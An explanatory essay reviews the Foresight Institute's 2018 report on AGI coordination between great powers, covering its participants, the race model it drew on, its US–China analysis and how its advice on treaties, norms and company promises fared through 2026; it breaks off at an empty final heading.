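# The Foresight Institute's 2018 report "Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination &amp; Great Powers"

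## What was the 2018 meeting, and who took part?

*Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, is a white paper on how governments, companies and researchers might avoid a dangerous race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It grew out of a one-day meeting held in San Francisco in June 2018 by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit based there. The institute published the paper that autumn. Its lead author was Allison Duettmann of the institute, who had nine co-authors.

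The Foresight Institute is older than most organizations that work on AI risk. By its own account, Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, a founder of nanotechnology, started it in 1986. By 2018 it worked on AI and computer security as well as molecular machines, mostly through technical workshops, prizes, fellowships and an annual strategy meeting on AGI.

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck (2025) define it as a model that equals or beats human experts across a broad range of tasks. Duettmann and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They complain that researchers use too many terms in too many ways, ask people to say which definition they mean, and refer readers to a talk by Duettmann for the options. The lack of a definition matters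 because any promise to slow down near AGI depends on someone being able to tell when AGI is near.

Duettmann and colleagues use "AGI race" to mean a competition to be first to develop and deploy AGI for the strategic advantage it would bring. They include actors who "are driven" to compete as well as those who choose to, so a company or government can be in a race it would rather avoid. Recent usage is often narrower. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concerns a race between the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, and forecasts that it will intensify. Those two countries are also, in practice, the "great powers" in the Foresight report's title. The proposed remedy is coordination, in which actors adjust their conduct to one another, by agreement or through shared norms, so that none gains by cutting safety.

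### The meeting in 2017

The choice of topic goes back to a smaller meeting, with 22 listed participants, that Foresight hosted in San Francisco on August 10, 2017, after noticing that some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy*, reports estimates of 0 to 80 years until AGI. The zeros came from people who counted civilization as a whole as a superintelligence, or who thought that some primitive AGI already existed. Many participants put significant probability on AGI arriving within 25 years, and the group gave some weight to it arriving in 5 to 10.

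Participants disagreed even about what AGI meant. The proposed starting point was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain. Some participants objected that superintelligence is different from AGI. The paper also cites an argument by participant Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive that corporations are already a first generation of AI.

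The group distrusted its own forecasts, partly because experts in a small community tend to repeat one another and partly because the date of AGI's arrival depends on what people decide to do. Most of the 2017 paper is therefore about risks, and the last of its three risk scenarios is cooperation among great powers. Duettmann explains the growing interest in that subject. Some researchers assume that much of the technical work on safety can only happen close to the arrival of AGI, because it depends on the kind of system being built, though not everyone accepted this. If they are right, time will be shortest when it is most useful, and coordination could let developers slow down at that point without losing to a rival.

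Participants also proposed topics for later meetings, and three stood out as especially useful: coordination among great powers, computer security, and the different ways AGI might arrive. In a follow-up survey, 72% of respondents chose coordination for 2018. Duettmann and colleagues do not give the number of respondents, and the result measures interest among people who already attended or followed these meetings.

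### One leader or several?

The 2017 group also argued over whether the world is safer with several developers of AGI or with one, a question that comes before any plan for coordination. Duettmann calls a world multipolar when several players are working toward AGI at the same time, and unipolar when only one is in a realistic position to reach it.

Those who preferred several players argued from history that extreme concentration of power invites corruption, as it did in totalitarian regimes. To them, a system in which many players check one another looked safer than trusting a small elite to act for everyone. Others replied that having the power to control people is separate from how one uses it, since a single dominant authority could forbid violence and coercion between individuals and otherwise do very little. That is logically possible, but it only weakly answers the historical argument,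 which was about what tends to happen to such authorities in practice.

The case against several players is more carefully worked out. Suppose the players have conflicting goals, and now and then one of them gains a short lead in offensive technology before the others' defenses catch up, with chance largely deciding who leads next. The current leader then has to expect that a rival will later have the same opportunity to attack, so each player has a strong reason to attack while it can. The argument loses its force if defense beats offense throughout the technology's development, or if a victim can always retaliate, because a short lead is then worth little. Even so, every player might have to spend heavily on defense and the means of retaliation.

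The main argument for a single leader was that it would have room to slow down. Reaching AGI first could bring a great advantage, so closely matched rivals have reason to cut corners on safety, while a leader far ahead can pause when it needs to. But it has to stay ahead, and others would have strong incentives to challenge it by other means, including nuclear weapons. Duettmann notes that this objection assumes that the challengers face no strong prospect of mutual destruction and that the leader's control is fairly weak. If challengers can put up that kind of fight, it might be more accurate to call the situation "weak" multipolarity with a lot of cooperation.

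Participants also disagreed about a tactic related to the unipolar option. One suggestion was that a leading developer might use cyberattacks to slow the runner-up and gain time for safety work, with fewer casualties than a conventional war. Some participants replied that such an attack could itself be destabilizing. The participants did not settle this dispute either.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from treating two periods as one. The worry about cutting corners concerns the years before AGI exists, while much of the worry about concentrated power concerns the years after. Someone could consistently want few developers beforehand and widely spread power afterward, though moving from one to the other would itself be hard. Duettmann reports no consensus and calls for further investigation, but considers cooperation worth studying either way, because players might cooperate to create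 a single leader or might need to cooperate to live safely without one.

In the 2018 report, Duettmann and colleagues assume a world of many actors, including two great powers, their armed forces, companies, laboratories, and individual researchers. They never use the words "unipolar" or "multipolar," although the topic that participants proposed in 2017 explicitly included that comparison. They touch on the debate when they recommend fewer competing teams to reduce the pressure to race, and when they warn that surveillance technology could help a totalitarian agency gain control of the world. But they never weigh one kind of world against the other, so the report is not an analysis of multipolar outcomes. The Foresight Institute later set up grants for work on "beneficial multipolar AI scenarios," which suggests that it was sympathetic to a multipolar world.

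### June 7, 2018

The second meeting took place on June 7, 2018, according to the newsletters of two organizations whose people attended, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI June 2018 Newsletter* (2018) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *June Newsletter* (2018). The Foresight Institute's newsletter describes a one-day meeting "around" Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The San Francisco conference ran from June 8 to 10, according to Effective Altruism's *EA Newsletter*, so the meeting fell on the day before. Many of the people Foresight wanted were probably coming to the city anyway. Two of them, Leung and Baum (2018), spoke at Effective Altruism Global that year and asked, in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, what to expect from national governments and bodies like the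 United Nations as AI gets stronger.

Attendance was by invitation. When the Foresight Institute (2019) announced the 2020 meeting in the series, it took applications.

The meeting was also timely because of several recent initiatives, which Duettmann and colleagues list. OpenAI had published its Charter and Google its AI Principles, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University had set up a program on AI governance, and both the British Parliament and the White House had formed select committees on AI. Meanwhile, the United States and China were threatening each other with tariffs. Duettmann and colleagues present the meeting as "a useful exercise in coordination" in itself, where safety organizations could share information and agree on common norms. They hoped this would avoid what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning parties can each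 act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is likely to go ahead, and everyone bears the consequences.

The largest group of participants came from institutes that study the risks of advanced AI. The report lists six people from the Future of Humanity Institute, including Stuart Armstrong, Jade Leung and Carl Shulman. Rob Bensinger and Malo Bourgon came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on technical AI safety. Richard Mallah and Jaan Tallinn came from the Future of Life Institute. Seth Baum directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank whose research, according to biographies from the Future of Life Institute (2019), deals mainly with AI and nuclear war.

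Two people each also came from the leading AI companies: OpenAI (Geoffrey Irving and Michael Page), DeepMind (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar) and Google Brain (Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson). Another two came from GoodAI, a smaller company that was running a prize competition on how to avoid AI races. None of these companies' chief executives is on the list.

Three participants worked on China. Jeffrey Ding had just written a study of Chinese AI strategy, Joe McReynolds of the Jamestown Foundation had edited a book on Chinese military strategy, and Qiang Xiao worked at Berkeley and at China Digital Times. Betsy Cooper of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and Eric Michaud of the firm Rift Recon worked on security. A handful of participants worked in cryptocurrency, including Matthew Liston of ConsenSys and Kevin Fischer of Crypto Lotus. Their presence helps to explain why a report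 on great powers has a chapter on blockchains, the shared ledgers that cryptocurrencies run on.

Nobody on the participant list gives a government as an employer, though Jim O'Neill, by then at the investment firm Mithril Capital, had worked at the US Department of Health and Human Services, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had a background in policy and politics. The only listed institution on Chinese territory is the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Dekai Wu worked. This was a serious limit for a meeting about coordination between Washington and Beijing, because the participants could discuss what the two governments might accept, but apparently no one could speak for either.

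The exact attendance is uncertain. Duettmann and colleagues list 51 participants, while the Foresight Institute thanks 53 in its June newsletter. The newsletter includes four people missing from the report (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Carrick Flynn, Terah Lyons and Tegan McCaslin) and omits two whom the report lists (Marek Havrda and Rion Snow). The lists share 49 names and have 55 between them, and neither document explains the difference. Ding and Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI joined remotely, as did Krakovna for parts of the day. Twelve of the 51 participants listed in the report had also attended the 2017 meeting.

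### How the report came together

All ten authors are on the participant list. When the Foresight Institute announced the report, it thanked the nine co-authors for "submitting their excellent paragraphs," and the text reads like a set of contributions that Duettmann assembled. It carries no bylines below the level of the executive summary, but a reader can sometimes guess the source from the citations. The treaty proposal comes from a paper that co-author Roman Yampolskiy wrote with a colleague, and much of the material on China comes from Ding's study. The chapters on computer security and blockchain cite one 2017 paper by Peterson, Duettmann and Mark Miller, all of Foresight, six times. Those chapters probably reflect the institute's own thinking more than the views of the 51 participants.

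It is harder to tell what the participants thought, because Duettmann and colleagues seldom attribute views to anyone at the meeting, and when they do, they refer to participants as a group. They call the recommendations preliminary and report no votes on them. The presence of OpenAI and DeepMind staff therefore does not show that either organization supported any given proposal.

The authors also acknowledge that their "generally Western backgrounds" are a limitation. They expect to have missed some framing effects, their term for the differences in vocabulary, culture and incentives that lead actors to see the same situation differently. They give the example of the phrase "good AI," which someone in the West may take to mean AI that respects human rights, a definition the Chinese government would be unlikely to share.

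The report has three parts. The first covers theories of coordination and compares an AGI race with the nuclear and space races. The second discusses the actors, with chapters on American and Chinese AI strategy, the military, private companies, and incentives for safety research. The third covers technology, specifically computer security and blockchain. Each of the eight chapters ends with recommendations and questions for further research.

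The writing continued for some time after the meeting, as the reference list includes a news article from August 1, 2018. The report gives no publication date. The best evidence for one is that *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019), the follow-up from the next year's meeting, links to a file of the 2018 report that Foresight stored under November 2018.

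## Why did the report expect an AGI race to be harder to manage than the nuclear and space races?

Duettmann and colleagues use a table to compare the incentives, capabilities and monitoring involved in a possible AGI race with those of the nuclear arms race and the space race. They expect AGI to be harder to manage on all three, because it promises profits, small groups might be able to afford it, and outsiders would struggle to see who was building it. After the table, they argue that a state close to AGI gives its rivals a reason to stop it by almost any means. The table has no citations, so its entries are best read as predictions, several of which can be checked eight years later.

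### Incentives

A nuclear attack would kill millions of people, which almost nobody wants for its own sake. Duettmann and colleagues think this gave the nuclear powers a strong reason to keep coordinating. AGI has no such deterrent, and companies expect to make money from it. The space race is a closer match, since countries had reasons to want space technology apart from beating each other. But the loser of that race lost some national pride and military advantage, while falling behind on AGI could be catastrophic.

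The nuclear half of this comparison wrongly equates using a bomb with building an AGI. Fear of nuclear war discourages states from launching nuclear weapons, but it didn't stop several states from building them.

This problem doesn't affect the point about profit, which has held up well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. These figures compare one weapons project with a whole industry, much of which serves ordinary customers. Still, most of the AI spending comes from private companies that expect to profit from it, and an agreement between governments would have to overcome that incentive.

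### The cost of entry

Nuclear weapons and rockets cost so much that, for a long time, only governments could build them. Duettmann and colleagues expected AI to be different, though they admitted that AGI might be very expensive. Development costs were falling, researchers shared many models openly, and distributed computing might remove the need for server farms. They thought lower costs would also weaken the case for joint projects. The International Space Station attracts partners partly because a coalition can outspend anyone who stays out, and that advantage matters less if a small group can develop AGI by itself.

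So far, the leading developers' need for server farms has grown. The largest AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

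On the other hand, matching what the leaders have already done can be much cheaper. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed far less infrastructure. The 2018 prediction therefore fits followers better than leaders. Followers' costs matter less than leaders' in a race to be first, but more for the report's other worry, that bad actors might get hold of a dangerous system.

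The report's own evidence on AGI projects also suggests less rivalry than a crowded race would involve. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), on which the report relies, found 45 projects trying to build AGI. Just over half were in the United States, and almost all, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or an allied country. The few in China or Russia had strong ties to Western organizations or to international academia. Few projects had military connections, and those were American academic projects with military funding. Many projects also shared staff or worked together, which Duettmann and colleagues took as a sign of a "relatively cooperative" field.

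Baum thought this concentration could make policy simpler, although most projects published their code, so people anywhere could contribute. But a count of projects is a poor guide to which ones matter, because it gives a small academic group the same weight as DeepMind. The count also depends on how thorough the search is. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports 72 projects in 37 countries for 2020, but *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) says the first survey had missed many, so the increase doesn't measure the field's growth. The description of the field as mostly American, with a few Chinese projects at the edge, is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

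### Monitoring

Making nuclear weapons takes distinctive materials and equipment, and both nuclear sites and launch sites are large enough to be seen by satellite. Duettmann and colleagues doubted that similar monitoring would work for AGI, because dangerous projects would look much like harmless civilian ones and nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need.

On the next page, however, the report quotes Duettmann (2017) saying that "hardware is relatively easy to monitor" and that software is the hard part. The two views are compatible if AGI might need very little hardware, but the report doesn't make this argument, and its position on whether monitoring is possible is unclear.

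The 2017 view looks better today. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and permits to map 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government with its own satellites and spies could presumably find more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts look for very large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found mismatches between what companies had announced and what was visible on the ground.

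But satellites can't detect chips, and they easily miss smaller sites inside existing buildings. It is also hard to tell from satellite images what a site is for, which was what worried Duettmann and colleagues most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection as highly feasible within a year, but unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like identity checks on customers.

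*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to fill the gap, including inspections, cameras in data centers, whistleblower programs, and records of who has owned each chip. The checks that rely on AI chips would fail if someone could train a powerful model across thousands of ordinary consumer devices. The 2018 report's table described something close to this, with cheap, distributed computing, so its entry on monitoring depends heavily on its entry on cost. As long as the most advanced systems need enormous buildings, outsiders can find most of the places where someone might be building AGI. The 2018 report was right that it is much harder to establish what happens inside them.

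### Stopping a rival at almost any cost

Duettmann and colleagues also argued that the closer one actor comes to AGI, the stronger its rivals' incentive to prevent it from using the system, "potentially at all costs." Rivals might act even if they only suspected that it was close. The leader might promise that its AI was safe and would benefit everyone, but this would be hard to prove technically, and rivals with different values might not agree on what counts as a benefit. The pursuit of AGI could therefore raise the risk of war, including nuclear war, before anyone had built it.

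Hendrycks and colleagues start from nearly the same premise but draw a more hopeful conclusion, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If every major power can sabotage its rivals' AI projects, and every power knows this, then none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. A state would begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and only as a last resort to missiles. Data centers are hard to protect from such attacks, since an underground one could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

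This partly gets around the problem of proof, because states don't have to believe a rival's promises, though they still have to rely on what they can see. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

The main objection comes from Jason Ross Arnold, whose *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states can make two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm that doesn't show up in the number of chips. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, which seems to have surprised American intelligence. Worse, each side knows that the other may attack on bad information, which is a reason to attack first.

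Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce the danger. This is a fair defense of MAIM, but it concedes most of what Duettmann and colleagues feared and leaves deterrence dependent on inspections that rivals have yet to agree to. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not hold back a determined rival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather build stability on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

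In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state with AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without it is to attack to prevent one, which reverses the order of events in the Foresight report. Sabotage short of war may be more likely. In the simplest game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. "At all costs" therefore seems too strong as a forecast, though the incentive to interfere is real.

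### Why rivals cut corners

The report's account of how racing makes developers careless comes largely from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short mathematical model. Armstrong also co-wrote the Foresight report.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

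Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity," which measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every team's capability and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. The leader can therefore raise its safety to the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. The leader's safety is 0.2 at enmity 1, which means an 80% chance of disaster, and 0.5 at enmity 0.4, which means a 50% chance.

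In the second case, if the second team lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6 to it, for an expected value of 0.3. To overtake the leader, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

Sharing technology may build trust, which lowers enmity and lets the leader take more care, but it may also help the second team catch up. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.4 while the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, the leader's safety remains 0.2 and the world is no safer.

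Sharing information about capability has a different effect, which depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum called µ. When µ is low, teams differ little in skill and cutting safety is the main way to win. For two teams with enmity 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (µ = 0.5) | Skill matters a lot (µ = 2) |
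|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is true throughout the model. It can be safer for teams to publish their capabilities than to keep them private when both enmity and µ are low, but secrecy is safer when µ is high.

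Duettmann and colleagues simplify this into a rule that sharing can help if one team is far ahead, because the leader learns that it can be careful and still win, but could be disastrous if the teams are close. The rule follows from the formula for a known lead, but it leaves out the finding that ignorance is always safest and the role of enmity in choosing between secrecy and openness. It is also hard to use, because teams that don't know how close they are can't tell whether to share until they have already shared.

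The report also lists having fewer teams as something that helps. In the paper, fewer teams usually make the race safer, but adding teams makes it safer when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The report suggests that the biggest practical effect of sharing information is probably greater trust. This may well be right, but it needs evidence from outside the model, where enmity is a fixed number that doesn't change when a team learns more about a rival. The model also gives a losing team no way to sabotage the leader, so it can't show whether a large lead would still be safe in the world that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

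### China and the United States

The chapter on government strategy contrasts a Chinese state that plans and acts quickly with an American one that barely acts. Many of China's leaders had trained as engineers, and the government could set up test zones for driverless cars perhaps five years before the United States. American agencies had program managers who understood the technology, but they seldom wrote policy and often went back to industry. The chapter also identifies some common ground. The United States could learn from China's experience with driverless cars, and talks on such manageable problems might prepare the two countries for harder ones. The chapter adds that most Chinese researchers thought AGI was too distant to worry about.

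The report presents two figures on China with too little caution. It says China aimed for an AI industry worth $1.5 trillion by 2030. It also quotes a 2018 article saying that the Chinese government had committed $150 billion to AI in its five-year plan, compared with $1.2 billion in US government spending on unclassified AI programs in 2016. From this it concludes that China had "severely outspent" the US government.

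China's AI plan of July 2017 set two targets for 2030 that closely match these numbers: a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, and related industries worth more than 10 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion. The larger figure therefore covers much more than AI companies. Somebody seems to have mistaken the smaller figure, a target for the size of an industry, for a government budget. Even if the figures were right, the comparison would set several years of Chinese spending against one year of American spending and leave out classified programs.

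The report also overrated China's progress in hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

The report expects the US Congress, White House and courts to "largely ignore the issue" in the near future, citing a long decline in the federal government's ability to pass laws and budgets. Any action the government took would depend on existing policy and on the priorities of individual leaders in the executive branch.

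The first part has aged badly. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, has proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. In late July 2025, both governments published formal statements on AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank skeptical of AI arms control, says the statements reached opposite conclusions. It argues that slowing everyone else down would suit China, which is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them.

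The forecast about the executive branch was better. The Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict sales of Chinese equipment to American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026, along with other restrictions on Chinese technology. According to Lawfare, the administration wanted to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths, the metals that many electronics need. Chip exports are just as exposed to such bargaining. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A single decision in Washington could therefore narrow the American lead considerably. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller lead is less careful unless enmity also falls.

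## What did the report advise, and how has the advice fared?

Duettmann and colleagues hoped that researchers and companies would start cooperating before governments did. By late 2026 this had partly happened. Company leaders and more than a thousand AI company employees had called for ways to slow AI down together, but companies had weakened their promises to hold back unilaterally. The forecast about computer security has fared better than the proposed remedies.

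### Advice to governments

The report advises states to start by cooperating on low-stakes issues such as driverless cars, which Duettmann and colleagues thought could create precedents and institutions. Shared benchmarks and frameworks would give negotiators some common ground. The advice is sensible, but states that are used to cooperating on cars might still stop cooperating in a dispute over AGI.

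The report also recommends letting foreigners with PhDs in machine learning stay longer in the country where they studied, so that they form friendships and research communities across borders. However, the executive summary describes the proposal as "focused on talent attraction," which is a competitive goal. A visa that keeps a Chinese researcher in California might build trust between China and the United States, or just move talent from one rival to the other.

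Another worry is that terrorists or criminals could put AI into cheap drones, giving small groups far more destructive power. The report's model for a response is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. This is an odd choice, since a ban would bind the governments that signed it, not terrorists. It could still help if it stopped manufacturers from mass-producing such weapons.

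### The Benevolent AGI Treaty

The most ambitious proposal, in *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), is for a special United Nations agency to build the world's "first and only AGI" with resources from member countries. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy model the project on the International Space Station. Every UN member would ratify a Benevolent AGI Treaty, which would make the system a public good and rule out monopolies.

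If the world isn't ready for a joint project, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose a watchdog that would track government and company AGI projects, with jurisdiction in every country and the power to freeze or shut down any program that broke the treaty. They think this body is even less likely than the joint project, because it is easier to unite people to build something than to create a group that forbids things. They conclude that an AI arms race probably can't be stopped, "only managed."

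Duettmann and colleagues give a milder summary. They mention a task force to monitor and enforce safety guidelines, but omit its power to shut programs down and the doubts about whether anyone would create it. They add a problem raised at the 2017 meeting, that the decisions of a global council on AI safety would lack force unless the council could decide efficiently and its members had reasons to comply. One suggestion was to sort AI systems into levels and agree on which to permit, perhaps excluding systems that improve themselves.

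The space station also required less of its members than the treaty would. Countries that joined it kept their own space programs, whereas under the treaty governments and companies would have to give up their own attempts at AGI. The rising cost of the most advanced systems makes a shared project more attractive than it was in 2018, but no such treaty exists. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more modest appeal, urging countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

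### Military rivalry and researchers' norms

In the chapter on military strategy, Duettmann and colleagues are pessimistic about governments. Each country will want military AI if it thinks the other is building it, large institutions move slowly, and committees have a poor record of carrying out long plans. They therefore focus on individuals, and prefer small meetings with particular officials to big media events, which tend to cast the two sides as adversaries. They also want each side to admit that the other has reasons to worry. For example, Americans feared Chinese military spending on AI, but the US government's largest funder of AI research was a military agency, DARPA.

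Researchers could develop informal safety norms and shun people who broke them, and governments could add formal enforcement later. Respected researchers could refuse to work for companies that behaved badly. But the report expresses doubt that this would be enough. People usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but nobody knows whether they would do so when the stakes are high and they can't learn from mistakes. The same doubt applies to the advice that states should practice on low-stakes issues. It is also unclear whether researchers outside the West could protest by refusing to work for such companies.

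A dispute in early 2026 gave these doubts some support. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use. The administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in response, the sort of social pressure the report had in mind, but the military still had an AI supplier.

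The idea that researchers could organize across companies has fared better. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon speed up AI research so much that no one could control the results. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind.

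The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. They therefore rely on the kind of leadership that Duettmann and colleagues thought unlikely. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, comes closer to the 2018 plan. In a comment beside the statement, he urges labs to start designing these tools before the government gets involved. The companies that Nolan names are all American or American-owned, so the statement is weak evidence that researchers' norms could spread across the Pacific.

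### What happened to the companies' promises?

The report's main advice to companies was to signal cooperation publicly, since outsiders can hold a company to a public statement. Duettmann and colleagues praised OpenAI and DeepMind's joint safety research and the principles of the Partnership on AI, an industry group. They thought such signals would be especially valuable from organizations that focus on making AI more capable. They expected that in China a statement from political leaders would carry more weight than one from a company.

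The report's best example was a promise in OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a company that kept this promise would be a team with low enmity. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and the Charter names no outsider to judge whether a rival is close enough to AGI or careful enough.

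The promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but it carries much less weight than it did. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for the company, and none mentions standing aside. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could involve a pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. That June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work.

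Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a rival. That is slightly too strong, because the company left the Charter online, but a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise to step aside. Altman says that OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change, but he doesn't explain what has happened to this one.

Anthropic has retreated more explicitly. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in November when they called the company "not a safe AI company," according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A company that pauses alone takes on the whole burden, and less careful rivals may overtake it. Publicity let outsiders notice these changes, as Duettmann and colleagues hoped, but gave them no power to prevent the changes.

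Companies have since moved toward proposals that would bind everyone. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

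OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This revives the 2017 idea of permitted levels and follows the report's advice to agree on benchmarks. But a model's skill at predicting text may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. As Constantin also points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, so for now the proposal is another public signal.

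### The antitrust problem

The 2018 report doesn't discuss competition law, which has become an obstacle to the kind of cooperation it recommends. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together in favor of stronger safety measures. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California.

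The plaintiffs argue that if the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would force them to, customers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say most of the alleged coordination took place in that one day of public statements, so they are treating cooperative signals as evidence of an illegal deal.

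Amodei's essay had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law to start. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs aren't against companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which is another route to a slowdown.

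A court may reject the lawsuit on the grounds that praising a rival's essay is not an agreement, but the threat of litigation could still discourage companies from the detailed talks that a real slowdown would need. Companies in the United States may need the government's permission before they can safely negotiate. This weakens the case for the sequence Duettmann and colleagues favored, in which private actors agree on norms and governments enforce them later.

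### Making safety research concrete

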